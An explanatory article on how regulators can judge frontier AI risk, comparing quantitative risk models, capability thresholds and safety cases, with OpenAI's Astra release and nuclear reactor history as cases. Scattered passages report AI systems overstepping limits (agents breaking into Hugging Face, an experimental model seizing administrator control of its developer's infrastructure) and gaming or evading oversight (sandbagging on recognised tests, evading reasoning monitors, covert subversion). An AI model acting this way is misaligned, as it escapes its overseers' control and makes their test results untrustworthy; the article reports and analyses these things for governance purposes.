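# Quantitative risk models and technical standards in the regulation of frontier AI

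## What regulators need to know about a frontier AI model

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. So far, companies have mostly decided for themselves whether a new model can be released after training and testing, and with what safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or a rule that only vetted customers get the full version. Regulators who want to take part in that decision, or check it afterwards, have to work out what the test results mean for people outside the laboratory, and specialists disagree about which evidence would show this.

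OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced the decision in August 2026 with a model called Astra. On August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Astra had done so well on hacking tests that OpenAI could not rule out "Critical", the highest level on its own scale. OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra wherever security fell short of new, stricter requirements. On August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had halted one kind of training for two weeks for models meant for release, and had put its largest planned training run on a longer hold. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did reach the Critical level and that its safeguards were now good enough. OpenAI released the model two days later.

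### From hazard to harm

Much of the evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model. One test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the score was too high because some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in.

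OpenAI's staff therefore also had Astra attack real, well-protected software. The supervising experts could watch for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break through the defences of a browser version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In separate tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. The two findings seem to conflict, perhaps because the testers let the model run for different lengths of time or defined "hardened" differently.

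All of this is evidence about a *hazard*, a source of possible harm. The hazard here is Astra's ability to find unknown flaws and write programs that exploit them. The *harm* is the resulting damage to people and property. OpenAI's catastrophic scenarios include a self-spreading attack on a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how large it would be. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes this definition from an international guide on safety standards. A severe hazard can carry a small risk if few people who want to do damage have access to it, or if the targets defend themselves well.

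*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated takeover of a company network. The takeover has 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

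### Baseline and uplift

Getting from a hazard to a risk takes a *risk model*, a structured account of the steps in between, with or without numbers. For deliberate misuse, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use four factors. In its simplest form the calculation is

$$R = N \times A \times P \times D$$

where $R$ is the expected damage per year, $N$ the number of attackers, $A$ the attempts each of them makes in a year, $P$ the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ the damage from each success.

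The example below is about criminal groups that lock companies' files and demand a ransom. Its numbers are invented and only show how the terms relate to each other.

| | No help from AI | With a strong hacking model | With the model and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $12 million | $12 million |
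| Expected damage per year | $100 million | $432 million | $192 million |

The $100 million is the *baseline risk*, the estimated risk if attackers had no useful help from AI. *Uplift* is the increase over this baseline due to AI, and it can refer to ability (a success rate of 8% instead of 5%) or to risk (another $332 million a year). The total risk more than quadruples, although no single factor doubles, because the increases multiply. Hacking tests give the most direct evidence about the success rate. How many new groups would join in and how often they would try depend on criminals, prices and police as well as on the model.

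Companies often don't compare a new model with a world without AI. Astra's system card, for instance, compares many of the model's results with those of GPT-5.6 Sol. That comparison is useful for tracking progress, but it shows only the change from one model to the next, and Sol could already help an attacker. Ziosi and colleagues list other baselines in use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world and competitors' models, and warn that risk can build up unnoticed when the baseline keeps changing. If every release added 10% to the expected damage, each would look tolerable compared with the one before, but ten releases would multiply the damage by about 2.6.

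For some harms there is no human attacker to supply a baseline. Murray and colleagues accept that their baseline step applies differently to loss of control, because without the AI the event could not happen at all. OpenAI also had to consider that Astra might do damage by itself, through unauthorised actions, and it had practical reasons for concern. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. Astra was not involved in that incident, but Yeni Şafak reported in *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* that an experimental version of Astra had gained administrator-level control over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and that staff did not notice at once.

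### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

OpenAI's Critical level is an example of a *capability threshold*, a level of model ability at which a company promises further safeguards. A model reaches the Critical level if it can either find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The definition doesn't specify a number of attackers, a probability or a sum of money. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), capability thresholds are the most common approach in companies' safety policies.

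A *risk threshold* is a limit on the probability or expected amount of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a set amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Other industries have had such limits for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

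Capability thresholds and risk thresholds can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Suppose a regulator allowed an uplift of at most $200 million a year in the ransom example. The unprotected model, at $332 million, would fail. Safeguards that kept newcomers out and stopped the existing groups from automating their attempts would reduce the uplift to $92 million, and the model would pass. It would still be above any capability threshold it had already crossed, because its ability would not have changed. Crossing a capability threshold triggers the demand for safeguards, but deciding whether they suffice requires a judgement about risk.

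Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company or regulator would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then use a risk model to find the capability level at which risk would exceed that amount, and set the capability threshold there. In 2024 they advised companies to base their decisions mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk were still very unreliable.

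OpenAI never stated how much risk from Astra it would tolerate. It judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and supported this with facts about them. For example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitors backed up the refusals, and at first only a small group of testers had access to the most advanced hacking functions. A regulator could learn a good deal about the hazard and the protections from *Path to Astra*, but it doesn't estimate how likely severe harm still was with those protections in place.

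### Companies' own rules, and everyone else's

The scale with Critical at the top comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023. It is a *safety framework*, a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI may not deploy a model rated High, the level below Critical, until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. For a model rated Critical, the safeguards must also be in place during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends what is needed, and the company's leadership decides. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but left themselves free to define them by ability, by estimated risk or in other ways. A company can also rewrite its framework, as OpenAI was doing while it prepared Astra for release,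 Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Rules that a company sets for itself can still delay its products. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic put off the release of its newest model by six weeks. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the filters against misuse did not yet meet the standard the company thought a more capable model required. Amodei also suggested that new legislation could let a federal centre decide when a pause in AI development is warranted. In this case, Anthropic itself set the standard, found that the filters fell short of it, and chose the length of the delay.

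Rules from outside a company differ in who writes them and how binding they are. A *law* comes from a legislature and binds everyone it covers, but it is often too general for an engineer to act on. Under the EU's AI Act, a *code of practice* is a voluntary document that supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models, the European Commission endorsed it, and a company can follow it to show that it complies with the Act. A *technical standard* is a specification written by expert committees within a standards body, and it is not binding in itself.

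A standard can gain legal force later, as the European Commission explains in its published answers on AI standards. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard on a given legal requirement, reviews the result, and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. This makes it a *harmonised standard*. A company that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirement, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. Codes of practice do not carry this presumption. The harmonised standards now being prepared for the AI Act cover what the Act calls high-risk systems, a category defined by use, rather than frontier models specifically.

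### Who supplies the evidence, and what should count

Developers produce most of the evidence because they have the models, staff and computers. Government institutes, including the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test some models. The US center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share unreleased models with it. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) quotes a Georgetown University analyst who pointed out that the center has far less staff and computing power than the companies whose work it examines.

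Astra also went through a voluntary White House review, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that officials had asked for no changes to its safety measures. It is hard to know how much weight to give this. The government asks for the most powerful models 30 days before release but does not plan to publish how it assesses them, according to Semafor's *View*, a column from August 2026.

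Non-profit organisations do several jobs. SaferAI, where Murray and colleagues work, builds risk models and grades companies' safety practices. Koessler and colleagues wrote their paper on thresholds at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. METR and SecureBio test models, and Anthropic now gives both access much like an employee's. The standards bodies include CEN and CENELEC in Europe and ISO and IEC internationally.

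There are three main views on what evidence should decide a case like Astra's. SaferAI and others who favour quantification want numerical estimates of the harm's probability and size, so that a regulator can compare them with a stated limit. Many developers and researchers would rather rely on capability thresholds and on *safety cases*, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Others think nobody knows enough to justify a single probability for harms of this kind, and want regulators to look for decisions that would have tolerable results across many possible futures.

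## The case for putting numbers on AI risk

When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden hacking help, it failed to refuse 8.5% of the requests. If every attempt had that chance of success and nothing else stood in the way, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, a monitor might block the account after the second try, or the answer might be useless to a beginner. To judge whether 8.5% is low enough, a regulator would have to estimate how many people try, how often, what stops them, and what damage they do when they succeed. People who favour quantification want someone to write those estimates down.

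### What numbers add

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a score on a hacking test is an input to a risk model, while a decision needs the model's output, in units of harm and likelihood. The effect of safeguards also has to be expressed in these units. In the ransom example, safeguards cut the uplift from $332 million a year to $92 million. Anyone assessing the safeguards needs the larger figure to tell how much they achieved and the smaller one to tell whether they were enough.

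Companies' own rules mostly use adjectives instead of numbers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, compares their rules on hacking. Microsoft's refers to "meaningful uplift", Amazon's to "material uplift" and Google's to "sufficient uplift", without clear definitions. An outsider would struggle to show that a company broke such a rule by releasing a model that gives hackers some help. Magic, a small AI developer, is an exception, having set one of its limits at a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find new flaws. In 2023, a draft of OpenAI's framework defined one of its risk levels partly by whether a model more than doubled hackers' productivity on key tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, for reasons that Jackson and colleagues say are unknown.

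Describing risk in words rather than numbers also makes it hard to learn from mistakes. Murray and colleagues point out that almost no outcome could contradict a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise and losses stay flat, its makers know it needs fixing. This check works for common crimes such as ransom attacks, but when an event is expected once in a century, a year without one is almost no evidence of whether the model is right.

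Explicit numbers also let outsiders dispute one assumption at a time. The ransom example assumed that a strong hacking model would raise the number of criminal groups from 100 to 150. A police specialist who thought 110 more realistic could use that number instead, and the expected damage without safeguards would fall from $432 million to about $317 million. It would be much harder to find the source of a disagreement over whether the risk was "high" or "moderate".

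Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, adds that verbal assessments often mix facts with the assessor's preferences, give no rational way to compare two risks when money is short, and usually overlook how one failure makes another more likely. Touzet and colleagues share her view but don't claim that numerical estimates are more accurate than verbal ones. They warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise, and the history of nuclear power has a good example of this.

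### The reactor study

In the 1950s and 1960s, engineers designed American reactors to survive a fixed list of severe accidents, using pessimistic assumptions and several layers of protection. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) recounts that nobody had a convincing figure for the chance that all of these safeguards would fail. A 1957 study estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). In the mid-1960s it tried to produce a better figure but published neither of the resulting estimates, one of which was a major accident every 500 reactor-years and the other a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion.

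In 1966 experts realised that a molten core in the new, larger reactors might break through the containment building. Officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission could no longer argue that the building would hold in every case, so they had to argue that a meltdown was very unlikely, and for that they needed an estimate of its probability. The manufacturers' figures were little help. General Electric put the chance of a routine disturbance combined with a failed emergency shutdown at less than one in 400 trillion, while other experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the commission, told his superiors that the company was using "fake probabilities".

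In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, for a study that became known as WASH-1400. Hanauer supported it but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" It was the first full *probabilistic risk assessment*, which lists the possible accident sequences and estimates the probability and consequences of each. Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A *fault tree* starts with the failure of a safety system and traces it back to the broken valves, lost power or human mistakes that could cause it. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years, say, and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, that sequence damages a core once in 100,000 reactor-years. Adding up the frequencies of all such sequences gives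 the total frequency of core damage.

Rasmussen won the commission's approval in 1973 with a rough estimate close to the familiar one in a million. The 1974 draft study put the probability at one in 17,000, nearly 60 times higher. It also found, surprisingly, that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single events that disabled several systems at once, rather than from the large pipe breaks that designers had worried about.

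The final version came out in 1975 and met fierce criticism. Its summary tried to reassure the public by comparing these very uncertain estimates with well-documented risks such as air crashes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged the use of the study as proof that reactors were safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation, appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis. According to the NRC's history *The Reactor Safety Study*, the committee praised the method but called some calculations "indefensible" and faulted the summary for ignoring uncertainty. In early 1979 the NRC accepted these findings, disowned the summary and told its staff to use the method with caution.

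Two months later, a small loss of coolant and a series of operator errors destroyed a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. WASH-1400 had listed both as major contributors to the risk of a meltdown. One accident could not show whether one in 17,000 was the right probability, but it showed that the team had identified important causes of accidents. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman described it as important for licensing, new designs and inspections. Today the NRC combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgement.

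The study was most useful for finding weak points, and its reputation suffered most when officials used its totals to reassure the public. An AI company that publishes a risk estimate for its own model will have much the same motive to reassure the public as the Atomic Energy Commission had.

### What existing limits mean in practice

The NRC's benchmark for core damage is a frequency below one in 10,000 per reactor-year. If 100 reactors ran at that limit, one core would be damaged every century on average, and the chance of at least one such accident in 40 years would be about one in three. Core damage does not necessarily harm the public, because the containment may hold. Analysts separately estimate the chance that it fails, and then the effects on people outside. WASH-1400 put the frequency of core damage at one in 17,000 for the reactors it studied, which would have met the benchmark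 but was far higher than the one in a million that officials had assumed.

The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours is much stricter. Murray and colleagues convert it into one failure per 114,155 aircraft-years, but that assumes an aircraft flies all 8,760 hours in a year. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would take about 333,000 years to reach a billion hours, and a fleet of 10,000 would take about 33 years. The limit covers failures of the aircraft, not every cause of a crash.

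No manufacturer can test a new design for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the parts. Suppose that an aircraft needs at least one of three control systems, and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three in the same hour is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-9}$$

which is one in a billion. But if an electrical fire knocks out all three systems once in 10 million hours, the true rate is about 100 times the limit. Paté-Cornell's point about failures that depend on each other therefore applies to numerical work too: a calculation that leaves out the fire gives a precise and very wrong answer.

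Partly for this reason, regulators also impose rules that ignore probability. Touzet and colleagues describe one that requires an airliner to be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. Nuclear plants still have to withstand a fixed list of accidents.

AI regulators also have no standard figure to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

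### Proposals for AI

Before choosing a number for AI risk, a regulator has to decide what the number would measure. Koessler and colleagues suggest that measuring risk over 12 months would suit companies' planning, but this would miss a biological weapon that took several years to build. They want limits on increases in risk to be set in absolute amounts, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. With a common unit such as expected deaths, a regulator could hold hacking and biological risks to the same standard. Capability thresholds set separately for each field might allow much more risk in one than in the other.

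A limit fixed in advance also makes it harder for a company to see its estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. But it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and General Electric's figure of one in 400 trillion may be an example. Koessler and colleagues propose that different people assess each step of a scenario and that regulators check the work. Exceeding a risk threshold would not by itself block a release, but the company might have to inform its board or the regulator, or run more tests.

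*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting in Oxford of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with the safeguards for each tier decided beforehand. In one example, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not. Estimates would have to be fairly precise for this to work, since a range from 0.5% to 10% would leave the tier undecided. Where the uncertainty is too large, the memo recommends defining the tiers by a set of harmful scenarios, with capability thresholds as the last resort. Several people from SaferAI and one of Koessler's co-authors helped write the memo, so the agreement between these proposals is weaker evidence than it looks.

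Caputo and colleagues would start by estimating the risk from hacking. Records of attacks go back to before AI, organisations already report incidents, and AI will probably break into weak systems before well-defended ones, so minor damage should give some warning of worse. They also point out that society bears the combined risk from all companies. If ten companies each released a model with an independent 1% chance of causing serious harm, the chance of at least one doing so would be nearly 10%.

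Jackson and colleagues focus more on how to produce the estimate. Their sample threshold covers models that change attackers' methods faster than defenders can cope, or that cause a "rapid or dramatic shift" in the threat. They admit that this is still vague and propose measuring it with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked variables in which the probabilities for one depend on the state of others. Their example is phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files. The variables include how credible the message is, who the attacker is, how often defences detect it and how fast defenders adapt.

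Invented numbers show why the links matter. Suppose filters let through 40% of convincing messages and 10% of crude ones. If AI raises the share of convincing messages from 20% to 70%, the share of all messages that get through rises from 16% to 31%. If defenders then improve their filters so that only 20% of convincing messages pass, the share that gets through falls to 17%. The AI model writes equally well before and after the filters improve, so a test of its writing would not detect the change. Jackson and colleagues do not propose a definitive limit, and think society should decide how much risk is intolerable.

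### How far the comparison with reactors holds

Rasmussen's team could look up how often some pumps and valves had failed. Attackers, unlike pumps, try to get around safety systems. Touzet and colleagues give the example of someone who uses the experience of 100 failed phishing attempts to design the next one. A risk model that gave every attempt the same odds would underestimate the chance that one eventually works. AI models are also harder to analyse than reactors. Developers train them on data instead of designing each part, and cannot fully explain how they produce their results, so nobody can list all the ways they might fail.

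Paté-Cornell argues that analysts can estimate probabilities even when there are few past failures to count. In the Bayesian approach, a probability is a degree of belief based on all the available information, including expert judgement, and analysts revise it as evidence arrives. They can also use data from similar systems, as the first analysts of nuclear power plants did when they used experience from the reactors in US Navy submarines.

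Borrowing works better the more similar the two cases are. A submarine pump is probably a good guide to a power-station pump. Past cyberattacks may be a reasonable guide to what a company loses when an AI-assisted attack shuts down its computers for a week, but they are a much poorer guide to how many people will take up hacking once a model can do most of the hacking for them.

Insurers already price the risk of attacks by people who change their tactics. Touzet and colleagues describe a widely used method, Factor Analysis of Information Risk, that simulates an organisation's yearly financial losses from cyberattacks. They concede that in practice it often treats causes as independent and so may understate the largest losses. Supporters of quantification can also reply that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model, even if it makes no estimate, in which case outsiders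 have no figure to challenge.

The US Navy's submarine safety programme is a harder case for Touzet and colleagues, because it does not use probabilities to certify that a hull will stay watertight. Nobody can verify such probabilities, so the programme requires measurements and test results instead. They conclude that AI needs both kinds of evidence, with estimates for most risks and firm guarantees against the worst outcomes. But they accept that nobody can yet give such guarantees for today's AI models, and call for research into systems that developers could prove safe. Until that research succeeds, regulators will have to judge the gravest risks without the guarantees that Touzet and colleagues consider necessary.

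## The case for capability thresholds and reasoned safety arguments

Most developers test whether a model can do certain dangerous things and, if it can, they add safeguards and argue that these are strong enough. They don't wait for guarantees or reliable estimates of risk. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine companies' safety frameworks in 2025, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Supporters of this approach can agree that risk is what ultimately matters, but they argue that a company can learn a lot before release about what a model can do, and much less about what other people will do with it.

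### Why companies start with capabilities

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares several kinds of threshold. The computing power used in training is the easiest to measure, but more of it does not always mean more danger. Risk thresholds address the danger directly, but future risks are hard to estimate reliably. Capability thresholds are a compromise, closer to the danger than computing power and easier to measure than risk. The forum is an industry association whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so it is defending its own members' choice. Still, the ransom example supports its argument, because the success rate is the only one of the four factors about which testers can get direct evidence before release.

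A threshold also lets a company decide how it will respond before any harm occurs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) argues that such an if-then rule keeps companies from adding safeguards too early or too late. Adding them too early can waste money on a model too weak to do damage. For example, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system, which aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, needs about 20% more computing power.

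But no monitor was watching the model that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had underestimated it. In response, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory during reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which amounts to another capability threshold. Such a rule works only if the company recognises in time how capable a model is.

Test results often conflict, and an argument can deal with that better than a single score can. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed its safety report in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the model scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on those for the High level and slightly higher on those for the Critical level. Among outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found both gains and losses. An average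 of these results would mean little. Someone has to explain which tasks resemble building a weapon and why the testers disagree. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and did less than its best. OpenAI rated it High in biology, and Mowshowitz leans towards agreeing but is not confident that it falls short of Critical.

### From threat to decision

Anthropic's current safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since July. Its first threshold concerns known types of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" (an undergraduate science degree, for example) make and use such a weapon, and if the weapon has serious potential for catastrophic damage.

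Whether a model crosses the threshold depends largely on what "significantly" means. If a model raised a student's chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the chance would be ten times higher but would have risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Anthropic does not specify whether the relative or the absolute increase counts, or how large it has to be. Staff also have to judge what a "basic" background is and when the potential for catastrophe is "serious".

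Anthropic's specialists collect test results and other evidence and use them to argue whether a model has crossed this threshold. The policy sets no specific test or pass mark. In 2023 Anthropic specified its tests in advance, but it stopped doing so a year later. It explained that fixed tests could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them all beforehand.

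Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic promises to keep its filters at least as robust as the first generation, control which trusted users may bypass them, pay outsiders who find ways around them, and guard the model against theft. It recommends that all developers meet the standard of a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

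Anthropic's other three thresholds cover new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive work, and the automation of research. None covers hacking, for which OpenAI rated Astra Critical.

OpenAI follows similar steps with its High and Critical levels. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it released that reached High for self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. In one test, the model had to work out from code and logs why experiments at OpenAI had failed. In another, it had to cut the time needed to train a small language model. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened access to the less restricted versions of the model.

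Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Its first level for hacking, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, requires "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Anyone who took "expected harm" literally would need a risk estimate to apply this threshold.

The wording is no more precise about when safeguards are good enough. Amazon's safeguards, for example, must "appropriately mitigate" the risk. The forum admits that words like "significant" leave room for developers' judgement and make companies' rules hard to compare. It also notes that the rules on hacking concentrate on unskilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm.

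### How a safety case works

If the rules depend on a company's judgement, outsiders need to see how the company reached it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers write a safety case for each system and use it to explain how they followed the more subjective parts of their frameworks. A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, and weak steps are easier to find when the argument is written out this way.

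An outside assessment now under way at OpenAI shows some of the parts. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to examine its models, partly to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz describes the plan of one of them, Apollo Research, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will spend four months checking four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. These claims could support the larger claim that no OpenAI model is doing this without the company's knowledge. The evidence and weaknesses below are examples of what a reader might look for.

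| Claim | Possible evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive for subversion | Training data and records of changes during training | Rewards for finished tasks may also reward hiding failures |
| Demanding tests do not provoke it | Results from testers who try to provoke it | The model may recognise tests and behave better in them |
| No model has attempted it during use inside OpenAI | Logs and past alarms | The logs may not cover everything |
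| Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it | Tests of the monitors on known cases | The model may leave its plans out of its written reasoning |

A reader who doubts the conclusion can look for the row that fails. A flaw in the logs, for example, would weaken the third claim without affecting the first.

Safety engineers have tried to make such arguments more exact by giving each claim a probability. If a conclusion depends on four independent claims and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is

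$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

With ten such claims it would be about 60%, so a long argument can be much weaker than any of its steps. The claims are rarely independent, however, and depending on how they are linked, the figure for four could be anywhere from 80% to 95%.

Apollo's claims don't form a simple chain, however, because the first three are reasons to think that a model isn't attempting subversion, while the fourth is a reason to think that OpenAI would notice if it did. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attempt and a 10% chance that the monitors would miss one. If the two are independent, the chance of undetected subversion is 1%. But a model that can recognise tests and hide its reasoning could defeat both protections at once, raising the chance to as much as 10%. This is the same problem as the electrical fire in the aircraft example. It is also a practical concern. OpenAI reported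 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning.

These probabilities would themselves be judgements, and they would measure confidence in the argument rather than the chance of a disaster. Even if a claim about filters is false, an attacker still has to build the weapon. To compare 81% confidence in a safety case with a limit on risk, a regulator would need a risk model to estimate what would happen if the argument failed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) includes a worked example that pairs a safety case with a risk assessment. It covers help with weapons of mass destruction and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims.

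### Risk Reports and safety reviews

Anthropic sets out its arguments in Risk Reports, the first of which it published in February 2026. It promises a new one every three to six months, covering all the models the public can use and some that only its staff can use. For each threat, Anthropic has to present the evidence and the safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic says on its website that the reports quantify risk, but the policy does not require a probability or a figure for expected deaths.

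Companies sometimes argue that a release adds little danger because other models are already just as dangerous. If Anthropic relies heavily on this argument in deciding to go ahead, the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. Anthropic must arrange an outside review only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The trust can also request a review in other cases. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and in the full process they publish their findings.

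OpenAI adopted safety cases after the Hugging Face break-in. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings complications that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

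OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how a model now moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff and then to release, with a safety review before each step. OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave during training, so at that stage it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Frontier models train without live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out. Once people use a model for real work, it has access to more systems, and OpenAI needs better evidence that it behaves as intended. The Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

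### When companies change the rules

Thresholds are supposed to commit a company in advance, but the company can rewrite them. Anthropic's changes are easy to follow because it publishes a list of them with reasons. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

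Anthropic ended that unconditional promise with version 3.0 in February 2026. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. It now promises to delay its most capable models only in certain situations, such as when it clearly leads or when all its competitors can show that they have contained the risk. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on in making important decisions.

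Other developers besides Anthropic have made the competition argument. In 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, Google's framework made its adoption of some measures depend on whether other developers took similar ones. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm that relaxing them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the competitor.

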